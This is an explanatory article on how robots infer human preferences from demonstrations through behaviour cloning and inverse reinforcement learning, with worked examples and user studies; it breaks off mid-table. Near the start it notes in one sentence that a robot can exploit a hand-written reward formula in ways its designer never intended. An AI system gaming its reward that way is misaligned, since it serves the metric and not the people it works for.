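# Learning what people want from robot demonstrations, and what demonstrations leave out

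## How does a robot infer what a person wants from a demonstration?

Learning from demonstration teaches a robot by example. A person does the task, steers the robot through it by remote control, or guides the robot's arm by hand, and an algorithm turns the recordings into behaviour the robot can produce alone. The main alternative is to write a formula that scores good behaviour and have the robot optimise it. Such a formula is hard to write well. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot can exploit it in ways its designer never wanted.

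A person might teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. Any path that ends with the cup in the right place completes the task, but the person also wants the cup kept upright and well away from the keyboard. These wishes about how the robot does the task are called preferences. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this scene to describe a common failure. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup level and not hitting anything, so the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. When the robot works alone, it keeps the cup level but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. This failure follows from the field's standard mathematics, applied correctly.

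### States, features and rewards

A robot's state at any instant includes the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects around it. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states the robot passes through in one attempt at the task. In the simulated coffee task that Merker and colleagues built, a trajectory has 21 states of 109 numbers each. People don't have separate preferences about each of these 2,289 numbers, so the researchers summarise each trajectory by a few features, written φ, which are measurable aspects of behaviour. The features in this task are the distances from the robot's hand to the laptop and to a person nearby, the hand's height above the table, and how upright the cup is.

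A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, and here it serves as a model of what the person wants. Its simplest form is a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

The reward weights w determine how much each feature counts. A positive weight on distance from the laptop means farther is better, and a weight of zero means the distance makes no difference. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used this weighted sum for tasks like driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how one consideration trades off against another. Some newer systems replace the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the state directly as input, but the inference works in much the same way.

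### Copying the motion or inferring the aim

The most direct way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning trains a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action, to reproduce what the person did. It needs no reward function or theory of what the person wanted. According to *Physical AI* (2026), its weakness is that the training covers only the states in the demonstrations. A slightly misaligned grasp puts the robot in a state the demonstrations didn't include, where the policy is less reliable, so errors compound.

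A robot that copies demonstrations can also link an action to the wrong cue. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) gives the example of a driving policy that receives the car's current speed as an input and learns to keep a stopped car stopped. The paper describes such errors as a persistent risk in imitation learning.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the demonstrated behaviour, and the robot then plans its own behaviour to score well on that function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Gammelli and colleagues compare this approach with behaviour cloning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert drive. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the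 expert never visited. An inferred reward might capture the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which the robot can apply anywhere.

Likewise, if someone moves the laptop to the other side of the desk in the coffee example, a cloned policy may well reproduce the old curve, now in the wrong place, while a robot with a positive weight on distance from the laptop plans a new curve. Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, adds that a robot working from the reward can do better than its teacher because it doesn't need to reproduce the teacher's wobbles. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning an important method in many areas of robotics and cites its success in guiding self-driving cars through unfamiliar surroundings.

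Near the demonstrated states, a cloned policy at least tends to do what the person did, but an inferred reward can send the robot along paths that nobody showed it, so a wrong weight carries over to every new desk. Wrong weights are easy to infer because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and no amount of data can separate some of them.

### The noisily rational model

To infer a reward from behaviour, the robot needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. It can't safely assume that people act optimally, because people guiding a heavy robot arm wobble, take detours and stop short. A method that only accepts a reward under which the demonstration is better than every alternative may find no useful reward.

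The usual repair is the noisily rational model, which many papers call the Boltzmann model. It has people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Good trajectories are likely, slightly worse ones slightly less likely, and terrible ones rare. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person's behaviour follows their reward. With β = 1, a trajectory that scores 2 points higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely. With β = 0, the person picks at random, so a demonstration carries no information about the reward. The normalising term Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over every trajectory the person could have chosen, so the probabilities sum to one. In the standard version, a single β covers all features, though recent work gives each feature its own.

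The noisily rational model is best seen as a convenient approximation of how people choose, and its predictions depend on which alternatives the modeler counts. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to Luce's choice axiom, a theory from mathematical psychology about choices between distinct options. Trajectories, however, have countless near-copies. In an online study, the researchers showed people two equally short routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, and 47.5% chose the left. A second group saw the same map with two close variants of the right-hand route added. The model treats each variant as a separate option and so predicts that the left share would fall to 23%, but 41% of the second group chose the left.

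### Two ways to fit the weights

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the formula in a different way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the robot's behaviour have, on average, the same feature values as the demonstrations. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a robot that meets the requirement earns as much reward on average as its teacher, whatever the true weights are. Many probability distributions over trajectories meet the requirement. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread-out, which favours no trajectory more than is needed to match the averages. That distribution is the noisily rational model, with β absorbed into the weights.

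Fitting it means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The direction in which to adjust the weights has a simple form:

(average φ in the demonstrations) − (average φ the model expects under the current w)

If the robot passes the laptop at an average distance of 40 centimetres in the demonstrations, but the current weights give an expected average of 25, the algorithm increases the weight on distance. It then recomputes the expected average and repeats these steps until the two averages match.

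Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of location data and 22 features of the road network, such as road type, speed and kind of turn. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route instead gave 72.4%. The best competing learning method reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning preferences, rather than from this particular way of learning them.

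Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in this basic form, returns one set of weights. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), introduced, returns a probability for every candidate. It starts from a prior, the robot's belief before it sees anything, and multiplies in the probability of each demonstration:

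P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

The original paper applies this to single actions instead of whole trajectories, with a confidence parameter α in place of β. It takes this approach because a typical problem contains too little information to single out one answer. The prior can include outside knowledge, for instance that most states carry negligible reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the robot minimises its expected loss by planning for the average reward under these beliefs. For learning preferences, the larger benefit is that the spread of the beliefs shows how unsure the robot is. The spread is only useful if it is accurate, and it can be no more accurate than the model of the person used to compute it.

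### The sum over everything the person did not do

Both methods need Z(w), the denominator of the fraction. For a robot arm, nobody can compute it exactly, because it involves every trajectory the arm could have followed, whereas the numerator involves only the demonstration.

This computation is manageable on a road map. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, but Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming to avoid listing them. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination and adds up the contributions at each road segment, so the amount of computation depends on the number of segments, about 300,000 in Pittsburgh. The same approach is impractical for an arm with seven joints, which has 10¹⁴ configurations even at a coarse hundred settings per joint, not counting speeds or the positions of objects.

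Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, call this term the main computational challenge of the maximum entropy approach and estimate it by importance sampling. The algorithm draws M trajectories from some distribution q that it can sample from, and corrects for how likely q was to produce each one:

Z(w) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(β w·φ(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ)

The estimate is best when q favours high-reward trajectories, but the reward is unknown. Finn and colleagues therefore alternate between improving the reward estimate and using it to train the robot towards better trajectories, which they add to the sample. With this method, a real robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack. With small batches, the researchers had to include the demonstrations in the sample, because otherwise the objective often diverged to infinity. Researchers still use importance sampling.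 Merker and colleagues use it for their coffee task, and Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use it in *Masked IRL* for an arm that hands over a mug near a laptop.

The robot's conclusions, and its certainty about them, also depend partly on which alternative trajectories its software happens to sample. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a seven-jointed arm carrying a mug, then ran the inference on each demonstration ten times, using a different sample of alternatives each time. In one case, two samples of 100 trajectories led to the same best guess but clearly different levels of confidence. In the laptop task, a variant that discounts near-duplicate trajectories gave more consistent results across samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories than the standard model did, but this advantage disappeared at 300. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the standard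 model was more consistent.

### Two hypotheses about a laptop

A case small enough to work by hand shows what all this does with an inconsistent teacher. Let there be only two possible trajectories. Both keep the cup upright and both reach the goal. One passes far from the laptop (feature value 1) and the other passes near it (feature value 0). The robot considers two hypotheses:

- A: the laptop does not matter, so its weight is 0.
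- B: the laptop matters, and its weight is 2.

Set β = 1 and give each hypothesis a prior probability of one half.

Under A the two paths score the same, so each has probability 0.5. Under B the far path scores 2 and the near path 0, so the person takes the far path with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and the near path with probability 0.12.

After the person demonstrates the far path once, the probability of B rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5) = 0.64. The increase is modest because an indifferent person would take that path half the time.

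In a second demonstration, the cup passes near the laptop. The pair of demonstrations has probability 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.105 under B and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under A, so the probability of B drops to 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.25) = 0.30. The robot now assigns a probability of 0.70 to the laptop being irrelevant. If the person does care about the laptop but was distracted, the robot's estimate is further from the truth than it was before any demonstration.

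| Demonstrations | Probability that the laptop matters (B) | Best-fitting weight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | – |
| 1 far | 0.64 | grows without limit |
| 1 far, 1 near | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 far, 1 near | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| 5 far, 5 near | 0.01 | 0 |

The last column gives the maximum entropy answer for the same data, with the weight free to take any value. Half the demonstrations are far, so the model must give the far path a probability of one half, which requires a weight of zero. (After a single far demonstration, no finite weight is high enough, which is one reason practitioners add a prior or a penalty on large weights.) The two methods agree, and more data with the same mix makes the Bayesian robot more confident in the wrong answer. Assuming the teacher is more reliable has the same effect. With β = 3 instead of 1, one far and one near demonstration are enough to lower B to 0.01, because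 a highly reliable person who cared about the laptop would almost never pass near it.

The near path counts as evidence only because of the normalising term, Z(w). In a 2019 explanation of the Bayesian update, the Stanford AI Lab leaves this term out and writes the probability of a reward as proportional to the exponential of the demonstrations' total reward. That shorthand is safe only if Z(w) is about the same for every candidate reward. Here it is 2 under A and 8.4 under B, and leaving it out would put B at 0.88 after the mixed pair instead of 0.30. The result also depends on which alternative paths are on the list. With a second near path included, a single far demonstration raises B to 0.70 instead of 0.64, although the person has done nothing different.

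With a weight of zero on the laptop, the robot chooses its route based only on its other weights. If the short way across the desk runs beside the keyboard, the robot carries the coffee that way. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that whatever varies across demonstrations does not matter to the person who gave them. Merker and colleagues find this assumption implicit in current methods generally.

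## Why do people leave things out when they demonstrate?

A person's demonstrations can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with indifference. Some things a person cannot show, because the arm won't move the way they intend. Others they don't think to show, because they are concentrating on something else. And some they don't know, because they misjudge their own wishes or haven't formed any. A better interface helps only with what people cannot show, and a reminder only with what slips their mind. (A scene that never calls for a feature also leaves it out, however good the teacher.)

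### Attention

In the coffee example, the teacher overlooked the laptop while concentrating on the cup. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) attribute such lapses to the limits of working memory, the information a person can keep in mind at once.

In the same group's laptop study, Merker and colleagues tested this by asking twelve people to guide a real robot arm while it held a mug. The researchers told everyone the four goals in advance (mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop, away from people) and repeated them before each round, so nobody lacked the information. In one round, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task using the reward it had learned so far. In a third, it named the one feature it was unsure about. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed starting set and measured how well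 the resulting reward picked out good trajectories.

Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories. The score fell by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after people watched the robot perform. People who knew all four goals still gave demonstrations that made the robot slightly worse, and watching the robot first did not help them.

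These effects are small, and attention may not be the only cause. Concentrating on the laptop is physically easier than pursuing four goals at once. The researchers also adjusted the fitting so that the demonstrations counted mainly as evidence about the named feature, which they could justify only in the round where they had named it. That adjustment doesn't obviously explain why the scores fell in the other two rounds.

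Long practice can also make teachers unaware of some of what they know. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that medical experts typically leave out about 70% of the decisions a procedure requires when they explain it to novices, because most of this knowledge has become unconscious. Surgeons described 22% more steps when a structured method prompted them to go through everything they relied on.

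This evidence is about speech, and a demonstration may capture some of what experts leave out when they speak, since they still perform the steps they forget to mention. But many decisions aren't visible in the motion. If a cook checks that the stove is off before reaching across it, the recording shows only an arm passing over a stove.

### Control

Even an attentive teacher has to convey the intended motion to the robot. In kinesthetic teaching, the person pushes the robot's arm through the task while its motors support the arm's weight. In teleoperation, they steer the robot with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a spacemouse, a knob that controls movement and rotation in every direction. In natural demonstration, they do the task with their own hands while cameras or a headset record them.

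In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), Vanc, Behrens and colleagues compared kinesthetic teaching with two forms of teleoperation. Eight people taught an arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measurement point with a probe and wrap a cable around a fixture. The robot replayed each of the 168 demonstrations, usually at least three times. No learning algorithm was involved, so a failed replay points to a problem with the demonstration.

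| | Kinesthetic | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful replays, peg | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Successful replays, probe | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Successful replays, cable | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Average length of a cable demonstration | 24 s | 65 s | 75 s |
| Mental demand (1 to 7, lower is easier) | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Kinesthetic teaching was the quickest and least mentally demanding method, but about two in five of its cable replays failed. The joystick did best on the peg, which needs little rotation. It did worse where people had to turn and move the gripper together, because they had to break the motion into separate commands. Most failures were slipped grasps, badly aligned probes and incomplete wraps, made by people who knew what they wanted but couldn't produce it. A few errors came instead from some participants leaving out the final placing of the object,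 which they were able to do.

In *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022), eight people rated a spacemouse about twice as laborious as kinesthetic teaching, which also gave smoother and shorter motions. With so few participants, small differences between the interfaces are weak evidence, but earlier work also favours kinesthetic teaching.

Vanc and colleagues point out that someone guiding a robot arm by hand has to watch its whole configuration as well as the gripper, and can leave it in a posture that suits the current step but spoils the next. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) notes that people who push a moving robot to correct it also change features they meant to leave alone. The paper addresses this by assuming that each push is about a single feature, which filters out accidental changes but loses information when someone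 wants to change two features at once.

Kinesthetic teaching can also fail to record part of what the person did. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) used behaviour cloning to train policies on 100 demonstrations per task from one practised person with each of three interfaces. Kinesthetic demonstrations gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. They worked less well for pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser, because the recording contained the arm's positions but not the force of the press.

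Li and colleagues also asked twelve students to try all three interfaces. Most preferred kinesthetic teaching for controlling the arm, but most would choose teleoperation to collect a large dataset, because moving the arm by hand is tiring. When the researchers analysed the quality of the recordings, they discarded those of the six inexperienced participants as too noisy, although a robot in someone's home would have to learn from people with similarly little experience.

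### Practice and consistency

Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Matters*, measured how much harm such noise does. In one experiment, 24 people guided a robot arm with seven joints around a cardboard box to press buttons. In another, 30 people guided a different arm to carry a bottle past an obstacle without tilting or jolting the bottle. For each set of demonstrations, the researchers measured how much properties such as path length and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) varied between demonstrations. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the sets into consistent and inconsistent groups.

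Robots that learned from consistent sets succeeded on 76% of the buttons, compared with 24% for inconsistent sets. On the bottle task, which gave partial credit, the scores were 0.79 and 0.25. Relatively few sets were inconsistent, so the results for those sets are less certain. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) finds that path length and jerk are unreliable signs of quality across tasks. But it uses their size in each demonstration, whereas Sakr and colleagues use how much they vary within a set.

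With practice, participants' success on the buttons rose from 52% to 85% over six rounds on two days, with the significant improvement coming between the first day and the second. At first, they forced the arm's shoulder joint to its limit to get past the box, but later they found a smoother way around it. A robot that assumed the early demonstrations showed what participants wanted might conclude that they preferred the arm contorted.

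People still leave things out when they demonstrate with their own hands instead of moving an awkward robot arm. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) had 20 novices lift blocks by hand while a headset showed a virtual gripper at their fingertips. Every demonstration completed the task when the researchers replayed it on the robot. Yet policies that learned from 30 such demonstrations lifted a prism-shaped block only about 15% of the time.

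Half the participants then practised with visual guides that showed a corridor for the hand, a range of grasp angles and a speed limit. Once the guides were off again, their demonstrations produced policies that succeeded 75% of the time. The other half practised just as much without guides, and their policies stayed at 15%. Two months later, on fruit that neither group had handled in the study, policies from the group that had used the guides averaged 85%, and those from the other group averaged 46%.

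Practice alone helped in one study but not in the other, perhaps because people can tell that something is wrong when a joint jams, but can't tell from using their own hands what the robot will have trouble learning.

All these studies measure quality by whether the robot completes the task, but a consistent teacher may not convey their preferences well. In Sun and colleagues' study, experts chose the corridor, which was 3 centimetres in radius at its narrowest. A person trained to stay inside it will follow nearly the same path every time, whether or not they care about the path. An algorithm that treats low variation as a sign of caring would then attribute the experts' choice to the person. This does no harm if the robot only has to copy the motion, but if it has to infer a reward, the training replaces one error with another.

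### What people do and what they want done for them

Someone with perfect attention and control could still demonstrate the wrong thing, because doing a task is different from having it done for you. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a driving simulator with 15 students aged 18 to 31.

In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as merging, changing lanes and turning at junctions. On a later date, they returned as passengers and rode through four test situations, each in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowledge, their own. The researchers disguised participants' own driving by changing the scenery, reordering the tasks and smoothing out jitter from the simulator's controls. After each situation, participants rated the styles for comfort,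 safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers used features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through a turn to score how defensive each drive was.

Overall, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 people preferred a different style in at least one situation. This preference for more defensive driving was significant in only two of the four situations: changing lanes while another car approached fast, and stopping at a light before a left turn. In a simpler lane change, people on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own.

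In each situation, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of these two styles correlated at 0.86. But between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style, and the defensiveness scores of the style they thought was theirs and their actual style correlated at only 0.40. One participant said a replay of their own driving left more room than they would have.

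The study had only 15 participants, and its main test treats their roughly sixty ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants could only choose the best of four driving styles, and the one they wanted may not have been among them. The simulator also didn't move, so speed may have felt different than it does in a car. Finally, people may describe whichever style they like as their own, which would produce the same strong correlation even if they had no real belief about how they drive.

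Later studies had similar results on the main question. *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021) reports a Florida Atlantic University survey that asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, but those who trusted or somewhat trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars wanted the car to drive as they do. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of German drivers on rural roads, could not confirm that people prefer a car that mimics them, though this does not show that they prefer something else.

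The survey and the simulator study by Basu and colleagues both found that people want a car to drive more gently than they do, but they suggest different reasons why people would demonstrate the wrong thing. The survey could only record how people think they drive, and most wanted something gentler than that. In the simulator, people wanted what they thought was their own style, but they were wrong about how they drove. If the survey is right, many people could tell a robot that they want something gentler than their demonstration, but if the simulator study is right, they would say "drive like me" without realizing that they want something gentler.

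This gap is harder to notice than a lapse of attention. When a teacher is distracted, their demonstrations vary, which is at least a sign that something is wrong. But a driver who always follows closely, and would hate to be a passenger in a car that did the same, gives consistent demonstrations. The noisily rational model fits them well, and with every mile it assigns more probability to a preference for following closely. Basu's later thesis, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, gave up demonstrations as a way to learn how people want to be driven and used their comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead.

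### Preferences that are not yet settled

The passengers in the simulator could at least say which ride they liked. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the stronger assumption that a person has a complete, true reward function before the robot arrives, and that the data reveal it more or less clearly. A deeper objection is that people may have no such function. On this view, a person has many partial mental models of the world, each with clear preferences for familiar situations. A true reward function has to be built by reconciling these preferences, and the result depends partly on the method used.

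The two views imply different behaviour for the robot. Suppose someone says that the robot should keep coffee away from the laptop, and confirms it when asked. If the reward already exists, the robot has nothing more to ask. If the person was only thinking of ordinary desks, the robot should also ask about cases where their wishes conflict, such as a desk where the only wide route around the laptop passes over a sleeping child.

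Some evidence suggests that people's preferences aren't a fixed list of weights. In the driving study, the gap between people's own style and their preferred style varied significantly between situations. Basu later modeled driving preferences as a mixture of several reward functions, with more parameters for how preferences change with the surroundings. This model accounts for preferences that depend on context, but not for preferences a person hasn't formed.

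People are likely to have some unformed preferences about trade-offs. In the *Asking Smarter Questions* user study, Merker and colleagues told participants the four goals of the coffee task and showed them three good trajectories. One participant still wasn't sure how much to prioritize the feature the robot asked about over the others, which is the kind of preference that reward weights express.

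A robot with one job on one desk doesn't need a complete theory of what someone values. To carry coffee across the desk, it needs preferences that stay the same from day to day and cover the routes it might take, and most people can probably supply those. This argument is weaker for inverse reinforcement learning in general, whose main attraction is that an inferred reward carries over to places the teacher never showed. The further the robot goes from the demonstrations, the more likely it is to need a preference the person has never worked out.

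The experiments on attention and control can't show how often people have a preference to convey, because the researchers gave participants their goals. That is a sensible way to measure how well people convey a known preference.

### More than one teacher

Robots often learn from several people at once, who may want different things. In the two-path laptop example, Ann has a weight of 2 on staying far from the laptop, so with β = 1 she takes the far path 88% of the time. Ben is in a hurry and likes the short way past the keyboard. His weight is −2, so he takes the far path 12% of the time. If the robot pools an equal number of demonstrations from each, half of them take the far path, and the best-fitting weight is 0. The robot therefore learns to ignore the laptop, although it matters to both people. If Ben were indifferent instead, 69% of the pooled demonstrations would take the far path,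 and the best-fitting weight would be 0.8, less than half of Ann's.

A cloned policy can keep two demonstrated habits instead of averaging them. In the two-month follow-up by Sun and colleagues, each participant demonstrated a left and a right route around an obstacle, and the trained group's policies went left 42.5% of the time and right 57.5%. This is fine if everyone accepts both routes. If one person wanted only the left route and another only the right, each would get the wrong one about half the time.

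Research on pooled demonstrations has mostly been about skill. Sakr and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that policies trained on good demonstrations from one person outperformed policies trained on larger sets from several people of mixed ability. Differences in what people want can look much like differences in skill in the data. Li and colleagues set aside inexperienced participants' recordings partly because of variation between people, which could come from unsteady hands or from different ideas about how to open a drawer. Recording who gave each demonstration would allow a separate set of weights for each person, but each set would be learned from far fewer demonstrations.

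## What can no number of demonstrations reveal?

Suppose a robot learns from one person who has settled preferences, never loses concentration, moves the arm exactly as intended and is willing to demonstrate forever. The robot would eventually learn what this person does in every situation that comes up, but not why, because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000) point out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations, because all behaviour then scores the same and whatever the teacher does is optimal. They call the general problem, that many rewards fit the same demonstrations, degeneracy. Their remedy is to pick, from the rewards that fit, one under which the teacher's behaviour scores much higher than the alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards to keep the answer simple. This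 gives the robot a reward to use, but the demonstrations are no more evidence for it than for the others that fit. When Amin and Singh (2016) set the penalty too high in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method went back to a reward of zero.

The noisily rational model rules out the zero reward, because a person with no preferences would choose at random. In this respect a perfect teacher is less informative than a slightly unreliable one. If someone takes the far path past the laptop 88% of the time and β is 1, the weight on distance must be 2. If they take it every time, the weight could be 2 with a very high β, or 200. The lapses show how strong the preference is, provided that they follow the model and the robot knows β. (Doubling β and halving every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged.)

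### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying a reward by any positive number doesn't change which trajectory is best, so a perfect teacher would give the same demonstration. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same constant to every state's reward is usually harmless too. In their example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a constant is safe here because we assume that all attempts last equally long, as they do in the coffee task. If an attempt ended when the robot put the cup down, a bonus of 1 per step would encourage it to delay.

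Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of changes that leave the best behaviour alone. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards as hints to help a robot learn faster. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential (it has nothing to do with the features φ). Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, add this to its reward:

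γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Over a whole trajectory, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the starting one appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. All trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

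A numerical example with three states shows this. A robot can carry a cup from the start to the end either directly or through a waypoint. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potentials be 5 at the start, 10 at the waypoint and 0 at the end, where no more rewards follow.

| Move | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to waypoint | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 5 |
| waypoint to end | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
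| start to end | 6 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 1 |

Under the original reward, the route through the waypoint scores 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the direct route scores 6. Under the new reward, they score 5 and 1. Both scores drop by 5, the potential of the start, so the waypoint route still scores 4 more. But an engineer who read the new reward would think the person cares about reaching the waypoint and is indifferent to what comes next, while the original reward puts nearly all the value on the last step.

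Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the additions sum to zero around any loop, so a robot can't gain from them by going in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no additions outside this family are sure to preserve the best behaviour.

This ambiguity remains even when the teacher's choices are noisy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a noisily rational teacher and assumed that the robot knows the probability of every action in every state. The teacher's choices reflect the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads, and the robot cannot separate the two from the choices alone. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

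With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward function has 50 unknown numbers, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the behaviour supplies only 40 independent values, 10 too few to determine the reward. Cao and colleagues fitted rewards to this case from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but didn't match the true reward.

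This ambiguity is much smaller when a reward is built from a few features. The coffee task's reward has four weighted features, and most potentials can't be written as a combination of them. But one badly chosen feature would bring the problem back. Suppose an engineer added "progress towards the goal", measured at each step as the reduction in distance. Without discounting, the total over a trajectory is the starting distance minus the final distance. This total is the same for every successful attempt, so no demonstration of the completed task could reveal the feature's weight.

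### The set of rewards that fit

Since the data can't single out one reward, Metelli and others proposed in 2021 that an algorithm should return all of them. This is the feasible reward set. For a teacher who behaves optimally, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define it as every reward function r for which

expected total r from the teacher's behaviour = highest expected total r that any behaviour could earn

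Ng and Russell had already described this set for problems with finitely many states and actions. In every state, following the teacher must be at least as good as taking any other action once and then following the teacher. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards, so the set is a region with flat sides. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality.

Estimating the set from data is feasible in small problems. When an algorithm can request samples of the teacher's actions and their consequences in any state, Lazzati and colleagues report that the number of samples it needs grows at most with the square of the number of states. A robot arm has far too many states for this bound to help. They also prove that no algorithm can learn the set efficiently in large state spaces without further assumptions, even if the rewards and the dynamics (the rules for how actions change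 the state) are linear in known features.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) explains that changing the teacher's action in a single state can shrink the set of rewards consistent with the teacher's behavior from a continuum to just one, or do the reverse. Finding the set exactly therefore requires knowing what the teacher would do in almost every state, and recorded data rarely cover that much. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that, under an older definition of the set, if the recordings miss at least one state at every time step, the only rewards certain to belong to it are nearly constant, and a constant reward is no more useful to a robot than a reward of zero.

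Lazzati and colleagues respond by replacing the yes-or-no test with a score. The closer the teacher comes to the best possible total under a reward, the more compatible that reward is with the demonstrations. Their algorithm judges whether a candidate reward is compatible enough, so it doesn't have to describe the whole set of compatible rewards. In problems with linear structure, the number of samples it needs to learn the dynamics depends on the number of features, not the number of states. This makes the problem tractable, but rewards that pass the test may still lead to different robot behavior elsewhere.

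Adding teachers can shrink the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known limit on how far each teacher falls short of optimal, and keeps only the rewards under which every teacher is within their limit. A new teacher never enlarges the set, and is sure to shrink it if they do things the others haven't done and have a low enough limit. The theory assumes that all the teachers share the same true reward, so it doesn't cover Ann and Ben, who have opposite wishes about the laptop. Even when the teachers agree, a uniform reward stays in the set, so the method needs extra rules to avoid choosing it.

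### The laptop beside the wall

The ambiguities above would remain if the teacher had demonstrated in every state. A much more ordinary one comes from the scene. Imagine a desk one metre wide with a wall along its left edge, and a laptop that always stands against the wall. A cup that passes 20 centimetres from the laptop also passes 20 centimetres from the wall. The two features have the same value φ on every trajectory, so

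w_laptop φ + w_wall φ = (w_laptop + w_wall) φ

and the robot can only learn the sum. If the wall were always 10 centimetres further away than the laptop, the extra distance would add the same amount to every trajectory's score and cancel out of the probabilities, so this would still be true.

Suppose the robot has learned, from any number of demonstrations, that the weights sum to 2. Someone then moves the laptop to the right edge of the desk. The robot can pass 0.2 metres from the wall (left) or 0.8 metres from it (right).

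| Weight on laptop distance | Weight on wall distance | Old desk: left, right | New desk: left, right | Choice on the new desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.4, 1.6 | 1.6, 0.4 | left |
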